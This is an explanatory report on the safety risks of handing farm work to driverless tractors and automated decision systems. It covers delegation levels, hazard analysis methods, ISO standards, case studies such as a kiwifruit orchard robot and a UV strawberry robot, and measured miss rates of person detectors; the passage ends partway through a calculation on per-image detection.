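# Risks of handing farm operations to autonomous machines and AI decision systems

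## What is handed over when machines run a farm

Autonomous farming is the use of self-driving machines and decision software for work that a farmer or hired operator would otherwise do: tilling, sowing, watering, fertilising, spraying and harvesting. Tractors that use satellites to steer in a straight line have been common for years. Tractors with nobody in the cab are newer, as is software that decides when to water or which plants to spray. Farmers who buy these newer systems mostly cite scarce labour and expensive equipment. Much of the saving, and much of the risk, comes from no longer needing a person there. A heavy machine can hit someone. It can also make a silent error, such as sowing too shallow all night, which is a mistake that sets off no alarm and shows up only in the crop or the environment.

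### Doing and deciding

A farmer can have a machine carry out a task, such as steering, opening a valve or switching a nozzle. The farmer can also let software decide when to sow, where to spray or how much water to give. This software is called a decision system.

The familiar scale for self-driving cars leaves out most of the decisions involved in farming. SAE J3016, an engineering standard, ranks cars from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Its levels cover the operational and tactical parts of driving but exclude the strategic part, as *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) points out. For a car, the strategic part is little more than choosing a destination and route, but on a farm it includes deciding whether to work the field this week at all. A tractor also moves mostly so that the tool behind it can do its work. *Toward an Agricultural Operational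 Design Domain* (2025) therefore places each machine on two axes, one for the automation of driving and one for the automation of the work itself. The second axis follows ISO 18497, the international safety standard for automated farm machinery, whose drafters deliberately did not adopt the car levels.

Machines can differ widely in how much driving and how much deciding they take over. John Deere's See & Spray uses cameras and machine learning to tell weeds from crop and sprays only the weeds. The software chooses where to spray, but the farmer still chooses the day, the field and the chemical, and a person normally drives the sprayer. TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm* quotes Deere's chief executive as saying that farmers used it on five million acres in 2025 and cut herbicide use by almost half. By contrast, a driverless tractor pulling a plough along lines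 that the farmer drew takes over a great deal of driving but very little deciding.

The word "autonomous" makes it unclear how much is handed over, because people use it differently. *Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture* (2021) reserves it for technology that needs no human intervention, and found no such technology in farming at the time. Machinery makers often use "fully autonomous" to mean that nobody is in the cab.

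### Four steps of delegation

With assisted steering, or autosteer, a person sits in the cab and does everything except keep the machine on its line. Jackson, a vice-president at the machinery maker CNH, calls automated guidance standard practice in *Why trust, not novelty, drives automation adoption*. According to AgWeb's *Solving the Labor Gap*, another maker, PTx, cites a Purdue University report in which adoption rose from 5% in 2004 to 90% by 2018.

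Supervised autonomy removes the driver but keeps a person who watches the machine, often remotely, and can stop it. At harvest, for example, someone normally drives a tractor and cart alongside the moving combine harvester to collect its grain. With PTx's OutRun kit, the combine operator calls a driverless tractor over and sends it away when the cart is full, so the supervisor is working right next to the machine (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). In the 2024 version, a truck driver still climbed into the tractor's cab to unload, according to Farm Show's *Retrofit Turns Tractors Autonomous*.

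In one-to-many remote supervision, one person oversees several machines through screens. At U.S. Sugar, a large grower in South Florida, one operator at a command station supervises five driverless tractors, according to the company's statement *Autonomous Farming Powers the Future of American Sugar*. The operator can still intervene, but has to divide attention among the tractors and depends on cameras and data links to see them.

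Full delegation means that a machine or software makes the decisions in a task and carries it out, with no person watching or approving while it runs. Clear examples are hard to find. The closest is a pairing announced in June by Sabanto (2026), which makes kits for driverless tractors. Sabanto's system drives the tractor, while a sprayer from Verdant Robotics identifies individual plants and weeds, chooses where to apply chemicals and adjusts the tractor's speed. Sabanto describes this as work without an operator in the cab, but the farmer may still be watching, because the kits send camera views and alerts to the farmer's phone.

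Industry scales define the highest level of autonomy somewhat differently. AEM, the trade association of equipment manufacturers, uses six levels. It illustrates level 4, supervised autonomy, with autonomous spraying, and level 5, unsupervised autonomy, with autonomous spraying and automatic reloading. The two examples differ in who refills the tank, and neither covers the choice of chemical. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) is more relevant to farms because it includes automated work beyond driving and treats that work as critical to safety.

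### How a driverless tractor does a field job

The job starts with someone driving the tractor once around the field while the system records the boundary, according to PTx's *OutRun retrofit autonomy kit*. The farmer then marks obstacles such as trees and waterways, according to AgWeb's *What Autonomy Could Mean to Your Farm*, which is sponsored material from PTx's parent company, AGCO. The resulting map sets a geofence, a digital boundary that the machine must not cross. One part of ISO 18497 (ISO, 2024) calls the area inside the geofence the autonomous operating zone and sets design principles to keep the machine from leaving it unintentionally. The map will not show hazards that have appeared since someone last checked it, such as a trench dug last week.

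Next, the tractor must locate itself. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by metres, which is too inaccurate for driving between crop rows. Farm machines use real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning, in which a fixed receiver at a known point tracks the same satellites as the tractor, and the tractor uses the receiver's data to cancel most of the error they share. No-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel* reports that Quint Pottinger, a Kentucky grain farmer who planted with a driverless tractor in 2026, gets accuracy within one centimetre on each pass. His corrections normally arrive over the mobile network, with a Starlink satellite link as a fallback. Losing the positioning signal itself would be a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables many machines or farms at once.

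Software then plans the passes and turns that cover the zone. It also controls the tool along the route, so that the plough drops at the start of each pass and lifts before the turn. Farmers can choose among route plans or lay out the passes themselves. AgWeb's *Kentucky Farmer Saves Thousands of Dollars Letting a Robot Run the Planter* reports that Pottinger's tractor cannot reverse under automatic control, so he and his employees fill in the corners by hand.

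While the tractor moves, its perception system scans for people and obstacles. The system consists of sensors, such as cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and the software that interprets their signals. The sensors vary by manufacturer. PTx combines radar, which works well in dust, with lidar, which works well at night but less well in dust. Sabanto uses video cameras and infrared sensors on the cab and front of the tractor.

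The software must use all this to decide whether to stop or continue. John Deere claims that its system classifies ground in camera images as safe or unsafe in about 100 milliseconds. A tractor moving at 5 miles an hour travels about 22 centimetres in that time, before it begins to brake. If the system classifies the ground as unsafe, the machine should enter its safe state, which usually means stopping with its tools switched off. Functional safety is the engineering work of showing that such parts fail rarely enough, and fail safely. The perception system can miss a person or obstacle, or it can trigger a false stop by reacting to something harmless. A more cautious setting generally reduces misses but increases false stops. How often either occurs depends on the operating conditions, meaning the fields, crops, weather, light and human presence for which the maker designed the function.

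After a stop, a person receives an alert. Miller's *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (2026) reports that Pottinger sees the messages on a tablet and can fix the problem remotely, let planting continue if it is minor, or send the tractor to a set place for an inspection. In KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*, he explains that the tractor halts between fields, sends him camera views, and crosses only after he confirms that the way is clear, and that he must confirm again before planting resumes. At Carbon Robotics, another kit maker, a remote team deals with stoppages instead of the farmer. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* gives a coyote or an irrigation pipe in the tractor's path as typical causes. This frees the farmer from handling stoppages, but the person who decides what to do may never have seen the field.

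### How automatic irrigation works

Irrigation needs no vehicle, so the farmer mainly hands over decisions about watering. In the simplest version, a timer opens the valves on a fixed schedule that the farmer sets. A fuller system connects a sensor, a forecast, a decision rule and a valve in a loop.

Probes in the soil show how much water the root zone holds. The forecast supplies the expected rain and the weather that determines how much water the crop will use. A common kind of rule keeps a running balance, which in its simplest form, without runoff and drainage, is:

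shortfall tomorrow = shortfall today + crop water use − rain − irrigation

The shortfall is the depth of water, in millimetres, needed to refill the root zone. The farmer or the supplier sets a limit, and the controller waters when the shortfall is about to exceed it.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. The limit on the soil's water shortfall is 40 mm. The probes show a shortfall of 36 mm, and the crop will use another 6 mm by tomorrow evening. Without rain the shortfall would reach 42 mm, so the controller opens the valve tonight and refills the soil in six hours at 6 mm an hour. If 15 mm of rain is forecast, the expected shortfall falls to 27 mm and the valve stays shut. If that rain misses the farm, the shortfall reaches 42 mm, past the limit, even though every part of the system worked as designed. The next probe reading should correct the water balance, provided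 the probe works properly and sits in a typical spot.

One setting determines whether the farmer or the software decides when to water. If the software only proposes a watering and waits for approval, the farmer keeps the decision. If it opens the valve overnight and the farmer reads the log in the morning, that task meets the definition of full delegation. This kind of controller also lacks a tractor's cameras, so without a flow meter or a pressure sensor it cannot detect a burst pipe until the soil readings drift.

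### How far this had gone by late 2026

U.S. Sugar's fleet is the clearest commercial case of one person supervising many machines. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) reported the launch in May, after an 18-month pilot. The five John Deere tractors work up to 24 hours a day on land preparation and cultivation. The company hopes to extend the technology to all 255,000 acres of its farmland within ten years. ASI's *Three U.S. Companies, One Autonomous Farming Solution*, a case study by the supplier of the control system, describes how the system sets disc depth and travel speed while cameras and sensors send data to the command station. ASI also claims that a single operator's output rose "several times over" in early results, but it gives no baseline and no count of stops or near misses.

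Pottinger's farm, by contrast, is a small family business with no control room. In April 2026 he told Miller that he planned to plant 90% of his corn and soybeans with one driverless tractor, and Miller put the job at 2,000 acres. Later reports itemise less. No-Till Farmer gives 850 acres of corn and KET, a Kentucky public broadcaster, gives 840. He had also sown 500 acres of winter grain the same way the previous autumn. In September, Morgan (2026) repeated the 2,000-acre figure in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* and credited him with the entire crop. Soybeans may explain the gap, but the itemised corn and winter grain total only about 1,350 acres. The pace is also uncertain. He told KET that the work took ten and a half days, which works out to 80 acres a day for 840 acres, while No-Till Farmer reports about 100.

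For much of that time nobody was watching. Pottinger checked every five minutes at first, then relaxed as he came to trust the text alerts. He had planned to check every six hours, while Sabanto recommends every four. The last check of the day was planned for about 11 p.m., with the planter sometimes running through the night. Pottinger still made the decisions. He laid out the passes and could change seed rate and depth from a screen. When the planter struggled to hold its depth at 3.5 miles an hour, he changed gear and slowed it to 2.8. This arrangement, in which a machine carries out a person's plan unwatched for long periods, falls between supervised autonomy and full delegation.

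Farmers have a financial reason to leave these machines unwatched for hours. Pottinger sold two 40-foot planters and bought one 20-foot planter with a small tractor. The smaller planter moves slowly, so it can cover the ground only by running for up to 20 hours a day. If someone had to watch it, much of the saving would be lost.

Both farms use retrofit kits, which add sensors and control software to an ordinary tractor. Sabanto's chief executive says 200 to 300 of its kits are in the field, and Miller lists tillage, seeding and mowing on sod farms among their jobs. Sabanto is still expanding its support for planting. In November 2026, High Plains Journal's *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had added support for the line of planter monitors that Pottinger uses. An OutRun kit pulled a chisel plough over 1,200 acres at Ledford Farms, a family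 corn and soybean business. The owner of such a kit can follow the work through live video and alerts in an app. Mark (2026), in *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless*, credits OutRun only with planning and carrying out "a simple field task with little human input". Jackson reports that farmers who test CNH's driverless tractors still go straight to the front camera view, and concludes that they "can't completely let go".

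Makers expect the next machines to be hybrids, tractors that a person drives to the field and then leaves to work alone, according to a report by Hexagon, a supplier of positioning technology, summarised in FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds*. Such machines are already on offer. John Deere keeps a full cab on its autonomy-ready tillage tractors, and Power Progress' *Kubota unveils autonomous solution, concept robot* (2026) describes an orchard and vineyard tractor that works with or without a driver. One reason to keep a driver is travel between fields. Pottinger is not allowed to send his tractor along a public road by itself, and he gave up some land so that most of his fields would connect.

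Full delegation of a commercial farm is still rare, and none of these farms has reached it. AgWeb reports that "very few farms" use even driverless fieldwork, and Miller cites an estimate of fewer than 50 US farmers planting this way in spring 2026. Deere aims for a fully autonomous corn and soybean cycle by 2030, while James Szabo, a contributor to Hexagon's report, thinks fully autonomous farms could be several decades away. At harvest, Pottinger's combine still has a driver. For crops that need picking piece by piece, *Towards a Unified Taxonomy of Agricultural Harvesting Technologies* (2026) describes machines that share the work with people as a practical intermediate stage where complete autonomy remains technically or economically difficult.

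## Hazard analysis: risks worked out before accidents happen

Tractor drivers do safety work that isn't in their job description, such as hearing a bearing start to fail, smelling smoke, seeing that straw has blocked a tool, and slowing down because a child is standing at the field edge. Without a driver, the machine must perform each of these tasks, or the hazard remains. Hazard analysis means finding such gaps, ranking them and deciding what to do about them before anyone gets hurt.

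The table pairs four of the driver's unstated tasks with equipment that could take them over. The pairings are examples, and a maker could choose others.

| What the driver notices | A possible replacement | The hazard if nothing replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| The noise of a failing bearing | Heat or vibration sensor on the bearing | The bearing overheats and may set dry straw alight |
| The smell of smoke | Smoke or heat detector with an automatic extinguisher | A small fire spreads to the machine and the crop |
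| A blocked tool | Load or flow sensor on each row | Part of the tool does nothing for hours, a silent error |
| A child at the field edge | Perception system that also predicts where people will walk | The machine reacts only when the child is already in its path |

These replacements detect fewer problems than a driver does. A heat sensor on one bearing does not detect overheating in the next one, and a text alert can report only what a sensor measures. Drivers also notice things nobody told them to look for. That ability is the hardest to replace, because an engineer has to identify a danger before choosing a sensor for it.

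### Three ways to search for hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists each component or function, the ways it could fail, and what each failure would do to the machine, to people and to the work. The team then rates how bad each effect is and how often the failure is likely to occur. For a planter, one entry might record that a blocked seed tube leaves one row without seed, which harms the crop but not people. FMEA usually covers failures one at a time, so it can miss the effects of several failures together.

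A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. The team writes "tractor hits a person" at the top and asks what would have to happen for that to come about. Some causes are enough by themselves (an OR branch), while others must occur together (an AND branch). Suppose a lidar misses one person in 100 and a camera also misses one in 100. If the two misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose that dust blinds both sensors in one encounter in 1,000. The chance of a double miss becomes:

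0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

That is eleven times worse, and almost all of it comes from the dust. These numbers are invented, but a real system had the same flaw. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (Bell, 2019) reviewed an earlier system for driverless orchard tractors in which every detection channel relied on the lidar. The camera added information, but a single lidar fault could still make the whole system fail.

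In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a team first describes what the machine is doing, where, and who may be nearby. For each dangerous situation, the team rates the risk and works out how reliable the protection must be.

### How one hazard sets the reliability demanded

ISO 25119, the functional-safety standard for the control systems of farm machinery, sets a required performance level from a, the least demanding, to e, the most demanding. The level depends on ratings of how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and the chance that someone can avoid the harm. On an ordinary tractor, part of that chance comes from the driver being able to brake, and this part is lost when the cab is empty.

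ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety of machine controls, uses the same three factors but allows only two answers for each, so it is easy to follow by hand. Bell's project used it to assess the hazard of a person being hit by a driverless vehicle that carried picking arms or pollen sprayers through kiwifruit orchards.

The first step was to describe the machine and its surroundings. The loaded vehicle weighed 1.9 tonnes and drove at up to 3 metres a second, in rows at least 5 metres wide and on slopes of up to 20 degrees. Weeds could grow to 0.8 metres. Orchards are nearly empty of people for most of the year, but Bell expected that people might approach the robot out of curiosity.

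The second step was to list how a collision could happen. A person might be in the vehicle's path, perhaps hidden by an object, or run into the path at the last moment. The vehicle might also leave its path because of a positioning error, a wrong instruction from the operator, a hardware fault or poor ground. Bell treated all of these as one hazard.

In the third step Bell rated that hazard twice, once for the project's own trials and once for commercial use. Both times severity was serious, because the vehicle could crush someone, and exposure was frequent, because staff were always within 30 metres during trials and a commercial harvest would bring in workers and onlookers. The ratings differed only on the chance of avoiding harm. In trials, people kept their distance from a fairly slow machine and had several ways to escape between the vines. In commercial use, Bell judged escape "scarcely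 possible", because untrained people would not understand how the robot drove and it might have less supervision.

The fourth step was to read the required level off the standard's chart, which gave d for the trials and e for commercial use. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level e fewer than one per ten million. The machine and the orchard were the same in both cases, so the limit was ten times stricter for commercial use only because there would be untrained bystanders and less supervision.

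A smaller, slower robot would have been inherently safer, but the project had already committed to a large one. To reduce the risk, Bell's thesis therefore proposes several different sensors in separate channels that check one another, backed by operating procedures and training. It also recommends seriously considering keeping people away in commercial use. If exposure became rare, the required level would fall from e back to d.

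One of these channels used lidar to find the reflective strips on high-visibility vests, which site rules required everyone near the robot to wear. The lidar sends out beams 0.8 degrees apart, and a vertical strip is about 5 centimetres wide. The farthest distance at which a beam is certain to catch an unobstructed strip is roughly:

range = strip width ÷ (2 × tan(half the beam spacing)) = 0.05 m ÷ (2 × tan 0.4°) ≈ 3.6 m

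The robot needed at most 1.4 metres to stop, including its reaction time, leaving a margin of 2.2 metres. This removes the hazard for trial staff in vests. It does little for the untrained visitors whose presence raised the requirement to e, because they are the least likely to be wearing vests. Protecting them depends on detectors that recognise a person in ordinary clothes, and only measurement can establish how well those detectors work.

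### An ultraviolet robot at the end of a row

Bell's ratings sort risks into broad classes. Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate a probability instead in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*. Their robot drives through strawberry tunnels at night and shines ultraviolet light on the plants to control powdery mildew, a fungal disease. The light damages human eyes. Growers repeat the treatment every week, so the robot has many chances to encounter a worker, a visitor, a child or an animal.

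The starting point was a hazard table from an earlier failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Entry F-G5 describes a worker approaching from the side while the robot is at the end of a row. The robot detects the worker only when they are less than 3.6 metres apart, switches off the lamp too late, and injures the worker. The table rates the severity as critical and the occurrence as probable. The earlier analysis had found that the riskiest moment was the change from one row to the next, when the robot has not detected someone coming from the side.

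Adam and colleagues divided the space around the robot into a green zone beyond 7 metres, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 metres and a red zone within 3 metres. They described the person, the robot and the detector as separate state machines, which are diagrams of the conditions each can be in and how it moves between them. All three advance in step with a shared clock. The person may come closer or leave. The robot spends ten times as long driving along rows as changing between them, and it pauses if the detector reports someone in the green or yellow zone.

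Together these form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. A program called PRISM works through every state the chain can reach and computes how likely a given outcome is. The team used it to calculate, for different numbers of ticks, the probability of a person being in the red zone while the robot was changing rows.

The inputs describe three kinds of people and three grades of detector. Someone who approaches the robot deliberately, perhaps out of curiosity, takes every step towards it with probability 1. A person who knows the risk enters the green zone with probability 0.5, the yellow with 0.5 and the red with 0.3, so the chance of entering all three in one straight approach is 7.5%. For a less aware person, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and the combined chance is 24.5%. The best detector detects a person 99% of the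 time in both outer zones. An average one does so 40% of the time in the green zone and 70% in the yellow. In the third case, there is no working detector.

The computed probability of injury was above 0.1 without a working detector and above 0.01 with an average one. The team counts this as a tenfold reduction in risk and equates it with safety integrity level (SIL) 1 in IEC 61508, a functional-safety standard used across industries. The best detector cut the risk a hundredfold, which corresponds to SIL 2. Greater awareness also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level without a good detector. A maker with a limited budget therefore has reason to spend on detection before warning signs.

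The ranking of the designs is more trustworthy than the probabilities, because the team chose the detection rates and the human behaviour. The hundredfold gain, for example, depends on an assumed 99% detection rate. Some simplifications make the result too pessimistic, such as counting anyone who enters the red zone as injured, although the harm from ultraviolet light depends on distance and exposure time. Others make it too optimistic, such as assuming that the robot always pauses once it has detected someone. A claim to SIL 2 would also need evidence about the hardware and software, which the team leaves to later work.

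### Describing the field before judging the risk

All of these ratings depend on where the machine works, and no established standard covered the kiwifruit team's orchard robot during the project. The first edition of ISO 18497, the farm standard, came out afterwards, in 2018. The team reviewed the standards for automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts used in factories and warehouses, and concluded that safety systems of that kind could not cope with such a variable environment. They therefore used ISO 13849-1, which suits almost any machine because it sets out a procedure and leaves the builder to describe the surroundings. Bell adds that the 2018 edition of ISO 18497 also called for makers to carry out their own risk assessment.

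*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, co-written by two employees of a subsidiary of the combine maker CLAAS, offers a method for writing that description. The method sorts operating conditions into the farm process, the fixed surroundings, the environment (weather, light, dust and radio signal) and everything that moves. Unlisted conditions are excluded, but a listed condition includes all its variants until someone narrows it. The team uses the hazard analysis to limit the conditions and revisits the analysis whenever the conditions change.

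The wheat-harvest example starts with an autonomous combine that may harvest day and night. Its autonomous function switches off only in heavy rain or dense fog. Trained staff first cut the headland, the strip around the edge of the field, to give the combine a clear boundary to detect. Other machines may carry grain away or sow the next crop in the same field, but people may be in the field only inside machines. A supervising operator coordinates the traffic.

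The authors then invent six scenes and compare them with this description. In one, a pedestrian with a dog crosses the far side of the field while a low sun threatens to dazzle the sensors. In another, spectators gather at the edge, some with umbrellas. They conclude from these two scenes, which both conflict with the rule about people, that nobody could effectively keep people out in normal operation. They add people on foot to the operating conditions, so the machine must now be able to deal with them. They also ban harvesting in dense dust because of a scene in which a tractor trails a cloud of it. Finally, they limit the permitted fields to Portugal instead of the whole world, since no worldwide certification exists, and set a minimum distance between the combine and other machines.

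If "humans" is listed, the rule about variants requires the maker's tests to cover a child lying in the wheat as well as an adult standing in stubble.

A second example, on tillage, exposes a danger in the method. It excludes people 2 metres tall or more because the imaginary detection software might mistake them for trees. But a tall person could still enter the field, and a machine that mistook the person for a tree could not detect that it had left its operating conditions. The paper describes both examples as highly simplified, and the wheat example gives its limits on slope, grain moisture and distance as letters without values. The examples show how to find gaps in a description, but nobody has yet used these two descriptions to validate a real machine.

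### What ISO 18497:2024 asks for, and what it leaves open

ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) replaced the single 2018 document with four parts. Part 1 sets out vocabulary and design principles for the whole machine, including start-up, operating modes, the presence of an operator, alarms, monitoring and the response to faults.

Under Part 2, which deals with obstacles, makers must guard against missed, late and mistaken detections. ISO lists 18 typical reasons why a system misses a person or obstacle or detects it too late. Crops or dust may hide a person, low sun may spoil the image, or a laser beam may point at the sky when the vehicle pitches on rough ground. A thermal camera may fail to pick out a person who is as warm as the surroundings, or the processor may be busy with other work.

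In most of these cases nothing has broken, but the performance levels mainly cover failures in the control system. A sensor can run for ten million hours without a fault and still miss someone standing behind tall maize. ISO states that there is "no sensing technology that works perfectly in all conditions" and that both the manufacturer and the operator must know the limits of the technology they use.

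Part 3 covers the systems that keep a machine inside its autonomous operating zone, but not the zone itself, according to the summary in *Agricultural machinery and tractors*, from the British standards body BSI. It therefore doesn't cover where the zone lies or whether its edge is a fence or a geofence. A machine could comply with part 3 and still operate in a zone that crosses a footpath.

Part 4 of the standard lists five kinds of evidence that a machine meets the requirements: inspection, measurement, testing, simulation and analysis, which includes FMEA, fault trees and Markov models (ISO, 2024). The standard sets a minimum number of kinds for each requirement, and the prevention of missed detections needs at least two. The maker must also confirm that the safety functions reach their intended performance level under ISO 25119 or ISO 13849.

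The manufacturer still decides which hazards count as significant. This is the most important decision, because the design principles do not apply to a hazard that the manufacturer's risk assessment finds is not significant. Detailed requirements depend on the machine and the job, so the final draft of part 3 leaves them to machine-specific standards or, where none is available, to the manufacturer's risk assessment. The series does not cover work on public roads. It mainly addresses injury to operators and bystanders, so it largely leaves out silent errors.

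*Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025) describes a workshop that the German machinery makers' association VDMA held with an industry electronics foundation in early 2024. Participants found the earlier edition of ISO 18497 insufficient for bringing autonomous farm machines safely to market, and the organisers set up a group to write better tests for detecting people. The new edition came out that July, so this finding may not apply to it. The paper also lists as open the more basic question of how to define functional safety requirements when there is no driver on the machine.

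### Probabilities without accidents

Engineers usually define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability. A new kind of farm machine has hardly any accident record, so someone has to judge that probability. For the kiwifruit robot, changing a single judgement about escape from "possible" to "scarcely possible" moved the requirement by a factor of ten, and two careful teams could easily disagree about that judgement.

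Events that nobody thought of are a worse problem, because they get no rating. In the operating-conditions framework, a description counts as verified once nobody can identify another scene that would change it, so a team that thinks of too few scenes will stop before the description is complete.

In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, John Shutske, a farm-safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, defends hazard analysis but concedes that data are lacking. He calls this a "chicken and egg" situation, since risk assessment often relies on past injuries and a new technology has none. He proposes that engineers, dealers, service staff and operators work out together what could foreseeably go wrong, using FMEA, fault trees and HARA to structure the discussion. He describes overlooking something that could occur as "a failure of imagination".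 He also quotes Hernan Hernandez of the California Farmworker Foundation, who asked in 2022 for more farm workers to take part because they know the terrain and the work. People with that experience are more likely than designers to list the driver's unstated tasks, such as noticing the smell of a hot bearing.

Shutske also argues that even small machines need a risk assessment. If a maker believes that contact with a 100-pound robot is harmless, the assessment should give it a low severity rating and record the reasoning.

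Shutske and his colleagues want makers to record what their machines encounter, so that data can replace some of the guesses. He considers hours of operation without an injury only a start. He thinks it is more useful to log the situations a machine met, how its safety functions performed, which encounters were near misses, and what the conditions were. Makers could pool these logs anonymously by job and sensor type, for instance for all lidar-equipped tractors doing tillage. Bell similarly suggested that the orchard robot could log the pedestrians it detected, so that the team could check its assumption about exposure.

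Within a few seasons, such logs could let analysts measure exposure rather than estimate it by judgement. They would help much less with missed detections, because a machine logs no encounter with a person it fails to detect. If that person steps aside in time, the near miss goes unrecorded. Finding those cases would require an independent sensor or someone to review the raw video.

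## Tests of whether machines detect people and obstacles

To count how often a machine fails to detect a person, testers need to know where the person is without relying on the machine. They put a person or a dummy in a known place, run the machine or its sensors past, and count how often the system reacts.

### Why fields are harder than roads

Methods that detect obstacles in cities may fail on farms, according to *FieldSAFE* (Kragh, Christiansen and colleagues, 2017). One reason is that software for cars can treat almost anything that sticks up from a flat road as an obstacle, while a mower's software has to allow for the grass it is supposed to cut. Another is that an animal the colour of its surroundings may not stand out in a camera image. Lidar alone is not enough either, because it cannot tell a person from some of the plants that a machine should drive over, according to *Comparing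 Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017).

Pedestrians in a street mostly stand or walk, but farm workers also crouch, bend over, climb ladders and reach into trees. Branches cover them from the side, and weeds cover them from below. Someone who has fallen may be lying in the weeds, unable to move. Bell warns that camera and lidar systems can fail to detect partly hidden objects, and says radar might detect them through vegetation. He also describes a driverless tractor with blind spots at its sides, at its rear and below its forward sensors.

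The difficulty of detecting people and obstacles depends on the job, so a system that works well in April may do badly on the same field in August. Happich and colleagues point out that dry soil and straw fill the air with dust, while damp conditions bring mud, water droplets and fog. Tillage usually takes place on nearly bare ground, whereas a harvester drives into a full crop.

Ditches and wires are also hard to detect. ISO lists holes in the terrain among the things that systems typically miss. A wire is above the ground, but it is thin and can easily fit between the beams of the kiwifruit robot's lidar, which are 14 centimetres apart at a distance of 10 metres.

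### How early a machine must detect someone

Detection helps only if the machine can still stop. During the delay t between detection and braking, the machine keeps moving at its full speed v and covers a distance of vt. It then brakes with a deceleration a. That takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The distance it needs is therefore:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a 0.5-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 2 m/s², a tractor travelling at 10 km/h stops in 3.3 metres, covering 1.4 metres before it brakes and 1.9 metres while braking. At 20 km/h, it stops in 10.5 metres (2.8 + 7.7). Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. If wet soil or a slope halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 km/h rises to 18.2 metres.

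These distances start at the part of the machine that would hit a person first, which may be a tool that sticks out ahead of the sensors. A wide tool also endangers people at the sides. Suppose the tool is level with the sensors and 12 metres wide, and so reaches 6 metres to each side. Stopping from 20 km/h takes 3.3 seconds, during which a person walking at 1 m/s covers 3.3 metres. The system must therefore detect people up to 9.3 metres to either side. Someone at the far corner of that area, 10.5 metres ahead and 9.3 metres to the side, is 14 metres from the sensors.

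Driving more slowly shortens the range but widens the angle. At 10 km/h the same corner is 3.3 metres ahead and 7.9 metres to the side, 67 degrees off the direction of travel. The stereo camera that Kragh and colleagues fitted to their tractor covers about 42 degrees to each side, so the corner would be outside its view.

### Miss rates by posture and cover

Kragh and colleagues recorded about two hours of mowing on a 3.3-hectare field in Denmark in October 2016. Their tractor carried a lidar, a radar, a thermal camera and three other kinds of camera. They set out adult and child mannequins, barrels and rocks, and asked four people to walk about at random. The four crossed the tractor's path several times and sometimes sat or lay down. A drone filmed from about 75 metres up to provide the true positions for comparison. The recordings are meant for testing other people's detectors and come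 without detection rates. *Multi-Modal Obstacle Detection in Unstructured Environments with Conditional Random Fields* (2017) offers a similar dataset from Australian orchards and a dairy paddock, with people and cows, but only 120 frames are labelled.

Pezzementi and colleagues measured how often detectors missed people. They drove a tractor through a Florida orange grove and a pickup truck through a Pennsylvania apple orchard, at about 5 miles an hour. Eleven people stood, crouched, walked or stepped out in front of the vehicle, and some stood on ladders. The team used mannequins to represent people falling or lying down. They labelled 76,662 images with people in them and noted how much of each person was visible. They then trained four detectors on some of the images and tested them on the rest. Three detectors came from research on street pedestrians, and the fourth was the team's own.

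The table gives the average share of people missed by the team's detector and by MS-CNN, the best of the street detectors overall.

| People in the image | Team's own detector | MS-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70% visible | 32.7% | 39.3% |
| 30% to 70% visible | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| Less than 30% visible | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Typical poses, including crouching | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Falling, lying or on a ladder | 58.9% | 80.9% |
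| Small in the image, mostly because they are far away | 52.4% | 69.7% |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the miss rates themselves. The scoring counts a person as missed if the detector draws its box too inaccurately, even though a rough box would be enough to stop a tractor. But the scoring is the same in every row, so the rows can still be compared, and MS-CNN's misses double when people are falling, lying or on a ladder. The table has no row for crouching alone or for weather, although the team recorded the weather for each video.

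A detector trained in one crop can also perform poorly in another. In the same experiment, a detector trained only in the orange grove missed 57% of people in the apple orchard. Training in both places cut that to 34%. Adding a large set of street images made the results slightly worse.

Detectors have improved a great deal since 2017, so these rates do not show how well a tractor on sale today would perform. Comparable public figures by posture for current machines are hard to find. Some newer studies test whether a system can detect obstacles it was not trained to recognize. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) tests a camera system on a French weeding rover. The system learns from 5,400 images of rapeseed without obstacles and then flags whatever looks abnormal, so its developers do not have to list every obstacle in advance. The test used another 3,000 images from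 rapeseed and 7,800 from maize, which was not in the training data. The obstacles included tarpaulins, fence posts and irrigation hoses.

People appeared only occasionally in this test, so it is much better evidence about detecting debris than about detecting people. The rover also drives at no more than 1.2 m/s, so with the delay and braking assumed above, it can stop within a metre. A tractor at 20 km/h must detect the same obstacle from about eleven times as far away to stop in time.

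### Missing an image and missing a person

All of these rates are per image, and a machine takes many images of the same person. Suppose a detector misses people in 5% of images and gets ten images of someone before the tractor has to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

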